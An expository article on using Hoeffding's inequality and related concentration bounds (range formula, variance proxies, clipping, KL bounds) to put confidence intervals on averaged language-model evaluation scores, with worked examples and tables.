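# Confidence Bounds for Averages of Bounded, Low-Variance and Gaussian Scores

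## What does a concentration bound say about an averaged score?

A concentration bound is an upper limit on the probability that an average of random quantities is far from the value it estimates. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, is one of the most widely used. For independent scores of 0 or 1, it uses the number of scores to give an interval around their average and a limit on how often such an interval misses the value being estimated. Some people who test language models use it to decide how many questions to ask or how much to trust a score of 72%.

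Many published scores come with no interval. Bean and colleagues, in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and rarely found statistical testing. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 16% of those benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. In 2026 the US standards agency NIST issued draft guidance that asks evaluators for confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade site Executive Gov.

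### Scores, averages and intervals

Suppose a model answers n questions and a grader scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. The sample average is the sum of the scores divided by n, so 72 correct answers out of 100 give 0.72. The evaluator usually cares less about those 100 questions than about questions of that kind in general. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes this precise by treating the questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen "super-population". The true mean, μ, is the average score over that whole population and over any randomness in the model's answers. With 0/1 scores, μ is the probability that the model answers a newly drawn question correctly.

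Scores are independent when knowing some of them does not change the probabilities for the others. Scores on questions drawn separately at random are independent. Scores on ten questions about the same passage generally are not, because a model that misreads the passage will tend to fail several of them. In the extreme case, an evaluator asks the same question 100 times and the model always gives the same answer. The 100 scores then provide no more information than one score, and their average is exactly 0 or 1, whatever μ is.

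The variance of a score is its average squared distance from the true mean, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the variance. For 0/1 scores, the variance is μ(1 − μ), which peaks at 0.25 when μ is 0.5 and falls to zero as μ approaches 0 or 1. Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, so the standard deviation of the average is σ/√n. For 100 0/1 scores with μ at 0.5, σ is 0.5 and the standard deviation of the average is 0.05.

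A confidence interval is a range computed from the scores by a method that captures the true mean, μ, with a stated probability. A symmetric interval extends a distance ε, its half-width, on either side of the average. The error probability, δ, is the chance of missing μ that the evaluator will accept, so a 95% interval has δ = 0.05. Coverage is the probability, over repeated samples, that the interval contains μ. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes coverage and width as the classic measures of an interval method. Neither is much use alone. For scores between 0 and 1, a method that always returned the whole range would have perfect coverage but give no information about μ.

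### The inequality for 0/1 scores

For n independent 0/1 scores with true mean μ, and any ε above zero, Hoeffding's inequality states:

P(|average − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The left side is the probability that the average differs from the true mean μ by at least ε. The right side shrinks exponentially as n grows and does not contain μ, so the inequality can be used without knowing μ. Under the stated assumptions, it ensures coverage of at least 1 − δ for every n, which statisticians call a finite-sample guarantee. The more familiar interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, relies on a large-sample approximation.

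To get an interval, set the right side equal to δ and take logarithms, which gives 2nε² = ln(2/δ). Solving for the half-width and then for the sample size:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

At 95% confidence, ln(2/0.05) is about 3.689. With 100 scores, the half-width is √(3.689/200), or 0.136, so a model that gets 72 questions right has an interval from 0.584 to 0.856. That range includes both mediocre and good accuracies. A half-width of 0.05 requires 738 scores, and 0.01 requires 18,445. The table gives the number of scores for other choices, rounded up.

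| Half-width ε | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 | 265 | 381 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 | 1,521 |
| 0.025 | 2,952 | 4,239 | 6,081 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 | 38,005 |

The half-width of a confidence interval is easy to confuse with its full width. *TEL'M* (2024), a proposal for testing language models, recommends at least 738 samples for an estimate "to within" 0.1 at 95% confidence. That figure is right if the whole interval is 0.1 long, but 185 samples are enough if it extends 0.1 on either side of the estimate.

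Halving the half-width requires four times as many scores, because ε enters the sample-size formula squared. The square comes from the σ/√n above. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only like √n, while the divisor grows like n. Reducing the error probability δ increases the required number of scores much more slowly, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% roughly doubles the number of scores. Cutting it from 5% to one in a million, a 50,000-fold reduction, takes less than four times as many (2,902 instead of 738, at a half-width of 0.05).

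The exponential is multiplied by 2 because the average can be too high or too low. By Hoeffding's argument, the chance that it is too high by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²), and swapping the roles of 0 and 1 gives the same bound for an average that is too low. Adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, traces the ln 2 in the half-width to this step. An evaluator who needs only a lower bound can ignore one direction and use ln(1/δ) instead of ln(2/δ). With 100 scores at 95% confidence, the lower bound is then 0.122 below the average instead of 0.136.

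The half-width also does not depend on the observed scores. A model that answers 97 of 100 questions correctly has the interval 0.834 to 1.106, but values above 1 are impossible. The evaluator can cut the interval off at 1 without losing coverage, but the lower half is still as wide as it would be for a model near 50%, whose scores vary far more.

### What the guarantee covers

The probability in Hoeffding's inequality is over random draws of questions. The true mean μ is fixed, and, as Seldin points out, the average varies from one draw to another. Once computed, an interval either contains μ or does not, so a 95% guarantee describes the procedure that produces the intervals. If many evaluators each drew their own questions and computed their own interval, on average at least 95% of the intervals would contain μ.

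A concentration bound covers only the random error from sampling the questions. It does not cover bias in the grader, which more questions do not reduce. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language-model judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If a model's true accuracy is θ, this judge passes on average a share 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ of its answers, so a model with a true accuracy of 0.50 will score around 0.60. With 100 questions, an average of 0.60 has an interval from 0.464 to 0.736, which includes the true accuracy. With 18,445 questions, the interval runs from 0.59 to 0.61 and excludes it. The interval is still valid for the judge's pass rate, which is the true mean of the scores being averaged. For models above 75% accuracy, the same judge gives scores that are too low on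 average.

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can remove this bias by subtracting 0.3 from the average and dividing the result by 0.6. The division also increases the half-width from 0.01 to about 0.017. In practice, the evaluator must estimate the error rates from answers that people have also graded, which adds uncertainty, and the rates may differ between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used one model's estimated judge error rates to correct another model's scores on MMLU-Pro benchmark questions. In one subject, the corrected comparison was confidently negative although the true difference in accuracy was positive.

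Judges that give ratings can shift too. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that, in a test of a financial advice assistant, adding one example of a 4-point answer to the judge's prompt changed the scores of other, unrelated answers. An interval computed under either prompt would not show this change.

A similar problem arises earlier, when the chosen tasks are unrepresentative. The inequality applies to the population from which the evaluator drew the questions at random, but often nobody drew them at random from any population. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that 27% of the 445 benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on convenience sampling, meaning that their makers used tasks that were easy to get. A 2026 NIST publication separates two targets that evaluators tend to confuse. Executive Gov's summary defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on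 a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" as performance across a broader population of similar questions.

Hoeffding's inequality can bound the error in estimating either the benchmark average or the average over a wider population of questions, provided that the graded questions are drawn at random from the set being estimated. Suppose a benchmark holds 10,000 questions and the evaluator can grade only 738. Drawing them at random without repeats makes the scores slightly dependent, but Hoeffding proved that the bound still holds. The evaluator gets a half-width of 0.05 for the average over all 10,000. Extending the result to a wider population requires assuming that the benchmark's questions resemble that population, and grading more of the same 10,000 cannot establish this.

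The guarantee also applies only to a single average, chosen before anyone looks at the scores. If an evaluator tries twenty prompts on the same questions and reports the best average, that average is likely to be high partly by luck. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition based on a single trial shot. If enough poor archers shoot, one of them will probably hit the bullseye.

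### Scores that are neither 0 nor 1

Many evaluations give partial credit instead of scoring each answer 0 or 1. A grader with a ten-item rubric may award a tenth of a point per item, so an answer that meets seven items earns 0.7. *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which proposes a test of whether a system understands a subject, grades answers from 0 to 1 and notes that Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average grade. The formulas above apply unchanged to such scores.

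The 0/1 formula is not valid for ratings from 1 to 5. For 100 ratings, it gives a half-width of 0.136 points, which can be far too small. Suppose a model's answers divide opinion, so that half of all ratings are 1 and half are 5. The true mean is 3, each rating has a standard deviation of 2, and the average of 100 ratings has a standard deviation of 0.2. That average would miss the true mean by more than 0.136 nearly half the time, although the evaluator had promised that this would happen at most one time in twenty.

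Comparing two models gives a third kind of score. When both models answer the same questions, Miller recommends using the difference between their scores on each question. If the original scores are 0 or 1, the difference is +1 where only the first model is right, −1 where only the second is, and 0 where they agree. The true mean of these differences is the difference between the models' true means, which can be negative, and the scores span an interval of length 2.

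Concentration bounds go back to Sergei Bernstein in 1924, according to *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018), though they are usually named after Hoeffding and Herman Chernoff, who published his in 1952. Hoeffding's 1963 paper covers bounded scores in general, and Bentkus (2004) reviews its three main theorems in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*. Theorem 1 applies to scores between 0 and 1 and uses their true mean. Theorem 2 uses only the endpoints of the interval containing each score. Theorem 3 uses the scores' variance and an upper limit on how far a score can exceed its mean.

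The 0/1 formula is the special case of Theorem 2 in which every interval runs from 0 to 1. It also follows from Theorem 1 as a weaker simplification, as *A survey of Chernoff and Hoeffding bounds* (Gerbessiotis, 2025) explains. The simpler bound can be much looser. If the true mean is 0.05, it limits the probability that 100 scores average 0.10 or more to at most 0.61, while Theorem 1 limits it to at most 0.13. According to Bentkus, nobody improved on the three theorems until 1995, when Michel Talagrand supplied missing factors in two of them. Theorem 2 is the natural place to begin for ratings and for differences between models, because an evaluator knows the ends of the scale before collecting any scores.

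## Why does the interval widen in proportion to the range of the scores?

The range of a score, R = b − a, is the length of an interval [a, b] that the evaluator knows in advance to contain every score. For scores with range R, Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width R times as large as for 0/1 scores:

ε = R √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

n = R² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The interval's width is proportional to the range R because rescaling the scores rescales the interval by the same factor. For example, subtracting 1 from a rating between 1 and 5 and dividing by 4 gives a score between 0 and 1. The earlier formula gives an interval for the mean of these rescaled scores. Multiplying both ends by 4 and adding 1 converts it to an interval for the mean rating. The new interval is four times as wide, since adding 1 shifts both ends equally.

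This argument assumes that the earlier formula holds for all scores between 0 and 1, including partial credit. Hoeffding's proof establishes this. It also shows exactly where the range enters, which makes it possible to extend the formula to some scores that have no finite range.

### From Markov's inequality to the range formula

The proof starts from Markov's inequality. If a quantity Z is never negative and has mean E[Z], then for any t above zero:

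P(Z ≥ t) ≤ E[Z] / t

For example, if Z were 10 or more over a fifth of the time, its mean would have to exceed 2. According to Sutherland's lecture notes, *Concentration Inequalities* (2025), Markov's doctoral adviser, Chebyshev, proved Markov's inequality.

Markov's inequality gives a weak bound when applied directly to a sum. Seldin uses it to bound the chance of eight or more heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. The mean number of heads is 5, so the chance is at most 5/8, while the exact chance is 56/1,024, or about 0.055. Chernoff's method instead applies Markov's inequality to an exponential of the sum, because the exponential of a sum of independent scores splits into one factor for each score.

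Take n independent scores X₁, …, Xₙ with true mean μ, and write Yᵢ = Xᵢ − μ for each score's deviation from the mean. The average is too high by at least ε exactly when the deviations add up to at least nε. For any positive number λ, that happens exactly when exp(λ(Y₁ + … + Yₙ)) is at least exp(λnε). Markov's inequality then gives:

P(average − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−λnε) · E[exp(λ(Y₁ + … + Yₙ))]

Since the scores are independent, the mean of the product of exponentials equals the product of their means:

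E[exp(λ(Y₁ + … + Yₙ))] = E[exp(λY₁)] × … × E[exp(λYₙ)]

Seldin stresses that the proof breaks down at this step without independence.

As a function of λ, E[exp(λY)] is the moment generating function of the deviation Y. Hoeffding's lemma, whose proof follows below, limits it for any score with range R:

E[exp(λY)] ≤ exp(λ²R²/8)

Substituting this limit for each of the n factors gives:

P(average − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(nλ²R²/8 − λnε)

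Every positive λ gives a valid bound, so the best choice is the one that makes the right side smallest. The derivative of the exponent with respect to λ is nλR²/4 − nε, which is zero when λ = 4ε/R². At that point the exponent equals −2nε²/R², so:

P(average − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²/R²)

The best λ depends on ε and R but not on the scores, as Seldin points out, so an evaluator can choose it before collecting any. As with 0/1 scores, doubling this bound to cover both directions and setting the result equal to δ gives the half-width at the start of this section.

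For the ten coin tosses, R is 1 and ε is 0.3, so the bound is exp(−1.8), or about 0.165. That is much tighter than 5/8 but still three times the exact chance. Most of the gap comes from Markov's inequality, not Hoeffding's lemma. Replacing the lemma with the coin's exact moment generating function, at the same λ, would lower the bound only to 0.150.

### Why Hoeffding's lemma holds

Let K(λ) be the logarithm of E[exp(λY)]. The lemma states that K(λ) is at most λ²R²/8. At λ = 0, K is ln 1 = 0, and its slope is the mean of Y, which is also zero because Y is a deviation from the mean. If the second derivative of K never exceeds R²/4, Taylor's theorem gives K(λ) ≤ (λ²/2)(R²/4) = λ²R²/8. It remains to prove this bound on the second derivative.

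The first derivative is:

K′(λ) = E[Y exp(λY)] / E[exp(λY)]

This is the mean of Y under a new set of probabilities. Each possible value y has its old probability multiplied by exp(λy), and dividing by E[exp(λY)] makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Differentiating again gives:

K″(λ) = E[Y² exp(λY)] / E[exp(λY)] − (K′(λ))²

Under the new probabilities, this is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, which is the variance. For a fair coin with λ = 1.2, the value used above, the reweighting raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to about 0.77 and lowers the variance from 0.25 to about 0.18.

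Reweighting changes how likely the values are, but it cannot make an impossible value possible, so the reweighted variable still lies in an interval of length R. No point in that interval is more than R/2 from the midpoint, so the mean squared distance from the midpoint is at most R²/4. The variance is the mean squared distance from the mean, which is never larger than the mean squared distance from any other point. The variance is therefore also at most R²/4, which completes the proof.

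*Details and Complements for Lecture 6* (2021), written for a statistics course, proves the limit on the variance by starting with variables that only take the values a and b. If b has probability p, the variance is R²p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5. Moving probability from the ends towards the middle without changing the mean can only reduce the variance, so the most variable ratings on a 1–5 scale are half 1s and half 5s.

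Seldin and Sutherland both prove the lemma by comparing each score with a two-valued score that has the same mean but always equals a or b. The two-valued score's moment generating function is at least as large at every λ. Any upper bound on this function that holds for all two-valued scores therefore also holds for scores in between, which is why partial credit does not widen the interval.

In *Rapid Approximate Aggregation with Distribution-Sensitive Interval Guarantees*, Macke, Aliakbarpour and colleagues (2020) study averages computed from samples of a database. They observe that Hoeffding-type intervals are close to the narrowest possible for large samples split evenly between a and b, but needlessly wide when few values lie near either end.

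### Ratings, penalties and several averages

Some evaluations ask language models to rate text on a scale from 1 to 5, which has a range of 4. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) does this with several judges per text. To estimate the true mean rating with a half-width of 0.1 points at 95% confidence, an evaluator needs 16 × 3.689 / (2 × 0.01) scores, or 2,952 after rounding up. The earlier table for 0/1 scores gives the same number for a half-width of 0.025, because 0.1 points is 0.025 of the range. The ratings should come from separately drawn texts, since several judges' ratings of one text are not independent.

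With only 100 ratings, the half-width is 0.543 points. An average of 3.8 then has an interval from 3.26 to 4.34.

The required number of scores depends on the range and the half-width only through their ratio, R/ε. Converting scores from fractions to percentages multiplies both by 100 and leaves n unchanged. A scale from 1 to 10 has a range of 9, so a half-width of 0.1 points requires 14,940 scores. The same half-width on a 1–5 scale requires 2,952, because it is a larger fraction of the range. A half-width of 0.225 points on the 1–10 scale is that same fraction of the range, so it also requires 2,952.

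Penalties can extend the range below zero. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, uses rubrics in which some criteria have negative weights. If a rubric awards up to 10 points and deducts up to 5, and the grader divides the total by 10, the scores run from −0.5 to 1. The range is then 1.5, so a given half-width requires 2.25 times as many scores as it would with a range of 1.

*PRBench* also proposes a normalised score, which adjusts each response's score by the lowest score possible for its prompt. Putting every prompt on its own scale from 0 to 1 would reduce every range to 1. But if the prompts have different penalties, this shrinks score differences more on some prompts than on others. The new average would then measure something slightly different, and multiplying it by a constant could not recover the original average.

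An evaluator who reports several averages usually wants all the intervals to contain their true averages at once. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) applies the range formula to the average response in each of K conditions and replaces δ with δ/K, so the chance that any of the K intervals misses its true average is at most δ. With 20 conditions at 95% confidence, the log term rises from ln(2/δ) = 3.689 to ln(2K/δ) = 6.685, which makes every interval about 35% wider.

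### Weighted averages and unequal ranges

Hoeffding's inequality also allows each score to have its own range, Rᵢ, and its own true mean. This makes it useful for an overall benchmark score that gives some tasks more weight than others. Multiplying a score by a weight wᵢ multiplies its range by wᵢ as well, so Hoeffding's lemma limits its factor in the proof to exp(λ²wᵢ²Rᵢ²/8). Multiplying the factors adds their exponents, and the rest of the proof goes through as before. The half-width for the weighted average is:

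ε = √( ln(2/δ) · Σwᵢ²Rᵢ² / 2 )

The evaluator must fix the weights before seeing the scores. If all n weights are 1/n and all ranges are R, the sum Σwᵢ²Rᵢ² equals R²/n, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

Because the weights are squared, one task can account for nearly all of the half-width. Suppose an evaluation has 100 tasks, each with one score between 0 and 1. With equal weights, the half-width at 95% confidence is 0.136. If one task has half the total weight and the other 99 share the rest equally, the half-width is 0.682, about the same as for four equally weighted scores. The heavy task alone would give a half-width of 0.679, so adding thousands of small tasks would hardly narrow the interval if that task kept half the weight. Even a weight of 10% on one task increases the half-width from 0.136 to 0.183.

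Mixing scales also widens the interval. If an evaluator averages 99 scores of 0 or 1 with one rating from 0 to 10, the single rating contributes 100 to the sum of squared ranges and the other 99 scores contribute 99. The half-width is then 0.192, compared with 0.136 when all 100 scores are 0 or 1.

If the heavily weighted task is a category with many possible questions, the evaluator can collect more scores from it. If category j has weight Wⱼ, range Rⱼ and nⱼ scores, the sum becomes ΣWⱼ²Rⱼ²/nⱼ. For a fixed total number of scores, this sum is smallest when nⱼ is proportional to WⱼRⱼ. In the example with half the weight on one task, grading 50 questions from that category and 50 from the others brings the half-width back to 0.136.

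### Variance proxies and the effective range

The derivation used the range only to limit the moment generating function. Other scores with a limit of the same form therefore get an interval of the same form. A variance proxy is a number s² such that, for every positive or negative λ:

E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²s²/2)

A score is sub-Gaussian if it has a finite variance proxy. Using this limit instead of Hoeffding's lemma makes the exponent nλ²s²/2 − λnε. The best λ is then ε/s², and the half-width is:

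ε = 2s √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

This is the range formula with 2s in place of R. Textbooks usually state the bound in terms of s, but writing it in terms of 2s, called the "effective range" here, makes different kinds of scores easy to compare.

For a bounded score, Hoeffding's lemma gives s = R/2, so the effective range is R. For a Gaussian score, the moment generating function of the deviation is exactly exp(λ²σ²/2), so s is the standard deviation σ and the effective range is 2σ. Despite the name "effective range", a Gaussian score can take any value, and nearly a third of Gaussian scores are more than σ from the mean.

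| Type of score | s | Effective range 2s | Half-width for n = 100, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.136 |
| Difference of two 0/1 scores | 1 | 2 | 0.272 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.543 |
| Gaussian with σ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.136 |

For bounded scores, the table uses the value of s that the range guarantees. Some bounded distributions have a smaller variance proxy, and therefore a smaller effective range.

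Variance proxies of independent scores combine just as variances do. As Scarlett (2025) explains in the lecture notes *Concentration Inequalities*, a weighted sum of independent scores with proxies sᵢ² has the proxy Σwᵢ²sᵢ². The formula for weighted averages therefore still works with 2sᵢ in place of Rᵢ, even if some scores are bounded and others are Gaussian.

Sources differ on whether the sub-Gaussian "parameter" is s or s². Sutherland uses s and warns about the inconsistency, while Scarlett uses s². A score between 0 and 1 has parameter 1/2 in Sutherland's notes and 1/4 in Scarlett's. An evaluator who mistakes 1/4 for s will report a half-width of 0.068 for 100 scores, half the correct value. For ratings from 1 to 5, s is 2 and s² is 4, so using s² in place of s doubles the half-width.

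Macke and colleagues use "effective range" differently, to mean the smaller interval that contains most of the data when a few outliers stretch the full range. Using the length of that interval as R in Hoeffding's formula would not give a valid guarantee.

### The observed minimum and maximum

The range must come from the scoring rules or other knowledge of the scores. A common mistake is to use the lowest and highest scores in the sample. Suppose a judge gives 99% of a model's answers a 5 and the other 1% a 1, so the true mean is 4.96. A sample of 100 answers has about a 37% chance of containing no 1s. An evaluator who then uses the observed range of zero will report that the mean is exactly 5. An interval that should miss the true mean at most 5% of the time will therefore miss it at least about 37% of the time. With the correct range of 4, the same sample would give an interval from 4.46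 to 5, cut off at the top of the scale.

Some outside assumption is necessary however the scores are used. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents a theorem, named after Bahadur and Savage, about methods that guarantee coverage of 1 − δ for every distribution with a finite mean. Whatever the actual distribution, the interval from such a method must contain any given number with probability at least 1 − δ, so the method cannot reliably produce intervals of finite length.

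The interval widens with the range because very large scores can shift the mean even when they are unlikely to appear in the sample. If one score in a million is a billion, those scores add 1,000 to the mean, but a sample of 100 has only about one chance in 10,000 of including one. Without a limit on the scores, the evaluator cannot rule out such values, so a guarantee for every distribution has to allow for them. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) lists finite variance, sub-Gaussianity and a known interval as assumptions researchers use to get informative bounds. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) adds that a known variance proxy can replace a known range.

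Databases often store a lower and an upper limit for each column of numbers, and Macke and colleagues require only that these limits contain all the data. Their "range trimming" method validly replaces one of these limits at a time with an observed extreme. Unseen high values could only raise the mean, so they cannot make a lower confidence limit too high. The lower confidence limit can therefore use the largest value seen instead of b, though it still depends on a. Similarly, the upper confidence limit can use the smallest value seen instead of a, but still depends on b. If all the ratings seen fall between 3 and 5, this shortens the upper side of the interval, while the lower side still has to allow for ratings of 1.

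### Clipping the scores

Clipping replaces every score outside a chosen range with the nearest endpoint of that range. The smaller range gives a shorter confidence interval, but clipping can also change the mean that the evaluator is estimating.

*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) clips scores in this way. On some dimensions, a response gets full credit for meeting a criterion, half credit for meeting it partially, nothing for an omission and minus half credit for an error. The total could run from −50 to 100, but the scoring rule raises negative totals to 0. Suppose a rubric has five criteria worth 20 points each. Half of a model's responses meet four criteria and omit one, so they score 80. The other half contain two errors and three omissions, so they score −20 before clipping. Clipping raises the mean from 30 to 40.

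Clipping reduces the range in this example from 150 to 100. With 1,000 responses, the half-width for the clipped scores is 4.3 points, so an interval around 40 excludes the unclipped mean of 30. The interval is valid for the mean of the clipped scores, which an evaluator may have good reason to use, but not for the mean of the original totals. After clipping, two errors and three omissions count the same as five omissions, so the average no longer reflects all of the harm from errors. Cutting off the finished interval at the end of the scale, by contrast, does not change the mean being estimated.

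Clipping from above can only lower the mean. *Double Clipping* (2023) examines the resulting bias in off-policy evaluation, which uses records of an old decision rule to estimate how well a new one would perform. Each recorded reward gets a weight, which can be very large. Capping the weights reduces the variance, but it also biases the estimate downwards when rewards are never negative.

Clipping high scores biases the average downward, which does no harm if the evaluator only needs a lower limit. If the mean of the clipped scores is above 0.6, the mean of the original scores is too. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) notes that reducing a range from [a, b] to [a, c] can make a lower limit much tighter. For scores that range from 0 to 1,000 but rarely exceed 10, clipping at 10 reduces the half-width by a factor of 100. The evaluator must choose the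 cut-off without looking at the scores in the average, and cannot use the result as an upper limit.

A two-sided interval for the original mean requires a limit on how far clipping can shift it. *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) derives such a limit for an algorithm that chooses among K options over T rounds and receives a sub-Gaussian reward each time. The algorithm clips rewards at a level high enough that each option's mean shifts by at most s/(KT)⁶. With 10 options and 1,000 rounds, that is s divided by 10²⁴. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the clipped rewards, and adding the maximum shift to the half-width gives a valid interval for the original mean. But this limit requires a known variance proxy, so it does not help an evaluator who knows nothing about the scores' extremes and clips them for that reason.

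## Can scores behave as if their range were narrower than it is?

The range formula has to hold even for scores split evenly between the two ends of the range, which vary as much as the range allows. Many evaluation scores vary much less. A strong model's average may be close to the top of the scale, or most answers may score near the middle of a rubric. An evaluator can use an average near one end to tighten the bound without any new assumption, but using the shape of the distribution is harder because the evaluator rarely knows it.

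### The most variable scores with a given mean

Take scores between 0 and 1 with true mean μ. The function exp(λx) is convex in x, so between 0 and 1 its curve never rises above the straight line joining its two ends:

exp(λx) ≤ 1 − x + x exp(λ)

Taking the mean of both sides gives:

E[exp(λX)] ≤ 1 − μ + μ exp(λ)

The right side is the moment generating function of a 0/1 score with mean μ. So among scores between 0 and 1 with the same mean, a 0/1 score has the largest moment generating function for every λ. It also has the largest variance. Since x² is at most x between 0 and 1, the mean of X² is at most μ, and the variance is at most μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ), which is the variance of a 0/1 score.

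Treating fractional scores as 0/1 scores is therefore safe but can make intervals wider than necessary. For 0/1 scores, the standard error, which is the estimated standard deviation of an average, is √(average × (1 − average)/n). Miller found that the report on the Llama 3 models used this formula for all its scores, including fractional ones such as F1, which gives partial credit, so its intervals for fractional scores tend to be too wide. If half of 100 answers score 0.6 and half score 0.8, the 0/1 formula gives a standard error of 0.046, while the general formula, which uses the sample variance, gives 0.010.

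### A bound that depends on the mean

The proof of the range formula replaced each score's moment generating function with exp(λ²R²/8), which does not contain the mean. Hoeffding's Theorem 1 keeps the 0/1 function instead. For any a between μ and 1, the same steps give:

P(average ≥ a) ≤ [exp(−λa) (1 − μ + μ exp(λ))]ⁿ

The right side is smallest when exp(λ) = a(1 − μ) / ((1 − a)μ). Substituting this value and writing a as μ + t gives:

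P(average ≥ μ + t) ≤ exp(−n · KL(μ + t ‖ μ))

KL(a ‖ q) = a ln(a/q) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − q))

KL(a ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and q. It is zero when a = q and grows as q moves away from a. For 100 scores with a true mean of 0.5, the chance that their average is at least 0.05 too high is at most 0.61 under this bound. The limit falls to 0.006 when the true mean is 0.95.

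The evaluator does not know μ but can check every candidate value q. The confidence interval consists of all q for which:

KL(average ‖ q) ≤ ln(2/δ) / n

If the true mean is q, the average breaks this condition with probability at most δ/2 on each side, so the interval contains q with probability at least 1 − δ for every n. The ends have no simple formula, but a computer can find them by repeatedly halving a search interval. The table compares the results for 100 scores at 95% confidence, with the range formula's intervals cut off at 1.

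| Average | Range formula | KL bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.364 to 0.636 | 0.367 to 0.633 |
| 0.72 | 0.584 to 0.856 | 0.589 to 0.829 |
| 0.95 | 0.814 to 1 | 0.868 to 0.989 |
| 1.00 | 0.864 to 1 | 0.964 to 1 |

Around an average of 0.95, the KL interval extends 0.082 downwards but only 0.039 upwards. A 0/1 score with a mean of 0.87 varies more than one with a mean of 0.99, so an average of 0.95 can plausibly lie further from the lower mean.

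By Pinsker's inequality, KL(a ‖ q) ≥ 2(a − q)², the KL interval is never wider than the one from the range formula. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a paper on machine-learning research agents, estimates that the KL interval is about √(4m(1 − m)) times as wide, where m is the observed average. This factor is 1 at an average of 0.5 and 0.44 at 0.95.

The gain is largest when every score is 1. KL(1 ‖ q) is then −ln q, so the lower limit is (δ/2)^(1/n), and its distance from 1 shrinks roughly like 1/n instead of 1/√n. A model needs 368 correct answers in a row to reach a lower limit of 0.99, compared with 18,445 under the range formula.

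The KL bound also applies to partial credit, by the convexity argument above, and to other scales after rescaling to 0 to 1. If 100 ratings from 1 to 5 average 4.8, the rescaled average is 0.95, and the interval for the mean rating is 4.47 to 4.96. The range formula gives 4.26 to 5. The scores can also have different true means, with μ as their average, as Bentkus notes. This helps when the questions are fixed and differ in difficulty.

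Rescaling usually does little to tighten the bound when comparing two models. Differences run from −1 to 1, so two similar models have an average difference near 0, the midpoint of the range. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the first model alone is right on 20 and the second alone is right on 10. The range formula gives a difference in accuracy of 0.01 ± 0.086, and the KL bound for the rescaled differences is almost the same.

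A better method is to treat "only the first model is right" and "only the second model is right" as two separate 0/1 scores. With an error probability of δ/2 each, the KL bound gives 0.0096 to 0.0360 for the first model's share and 0.0033 to 0.0223 for the second's. Subtracting opposite ends of these two intervals puts the difference between −0.013 and 0.033, an interval less than a third as wide as the one from the range formula. Seldin covers this approach as the "split-kl" inequality.

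### The smallest valid variance proxy

Since the KL interval's width depends on the average, no single effective range describes it. But some distributions do have a smaller effective range than R. To find it, let K(λ) again be the logarithm of E[exp(λ(X − μ))]. Since a variance proxy s² must satisfy K(λ) ≤ λ²s²/2 for every λ, the smallest valid one is the largest value of:

2K(λ)/λ²

*On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (Arbel, Marchal and Nguyen, 2019) uses this ratio to compare the smallest proxy with the variance. The ratio approaches the variance σ² as λ approaches zero, so no proxy can be smaller than σ². The smallest proxy equals σ² only if the ratio never exceeds σ², which requires the mean of (X − μ)³ to be zero and the mean of (X − μ)⁴ to be at most 3σ⁴. Among 0/1 scores, only those with a mean of 0.5 meet the first condition.

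For a 0/1 score that equals 1 with probability p, Michael Kearns and Lawrence Saul published the smallest proxy in 1998:

s² = (1 − 2p) / (2 ln((1 − p)/p))

At p = 0.5 the formula is undefined, but its limit is 1/4, the value from Hoeffding's lemma. Berend and Kontorovich gave a rigorous proof of the formula in *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass* (2012). The formula is the maximum of the ratio 2K(λ)/λ², reached at λ = 2 ln((1 − p)/p). *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* (2026) notes that reweighting by exp(λx) at this λ swaps the probabilities of 0 and 1. By the convexity argument, the same s² is a valid proxy for any score between 0 and 1 with mean p, though often not the smallest.

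The table gives the smallest proxies for several kinds of score.

| Scores | Range | Variance | Smallest proxy s² | Effective range 2s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1, p = 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0/1, p = 0.05 | 1 | 0.0475 | 0.153 | 0.78 |
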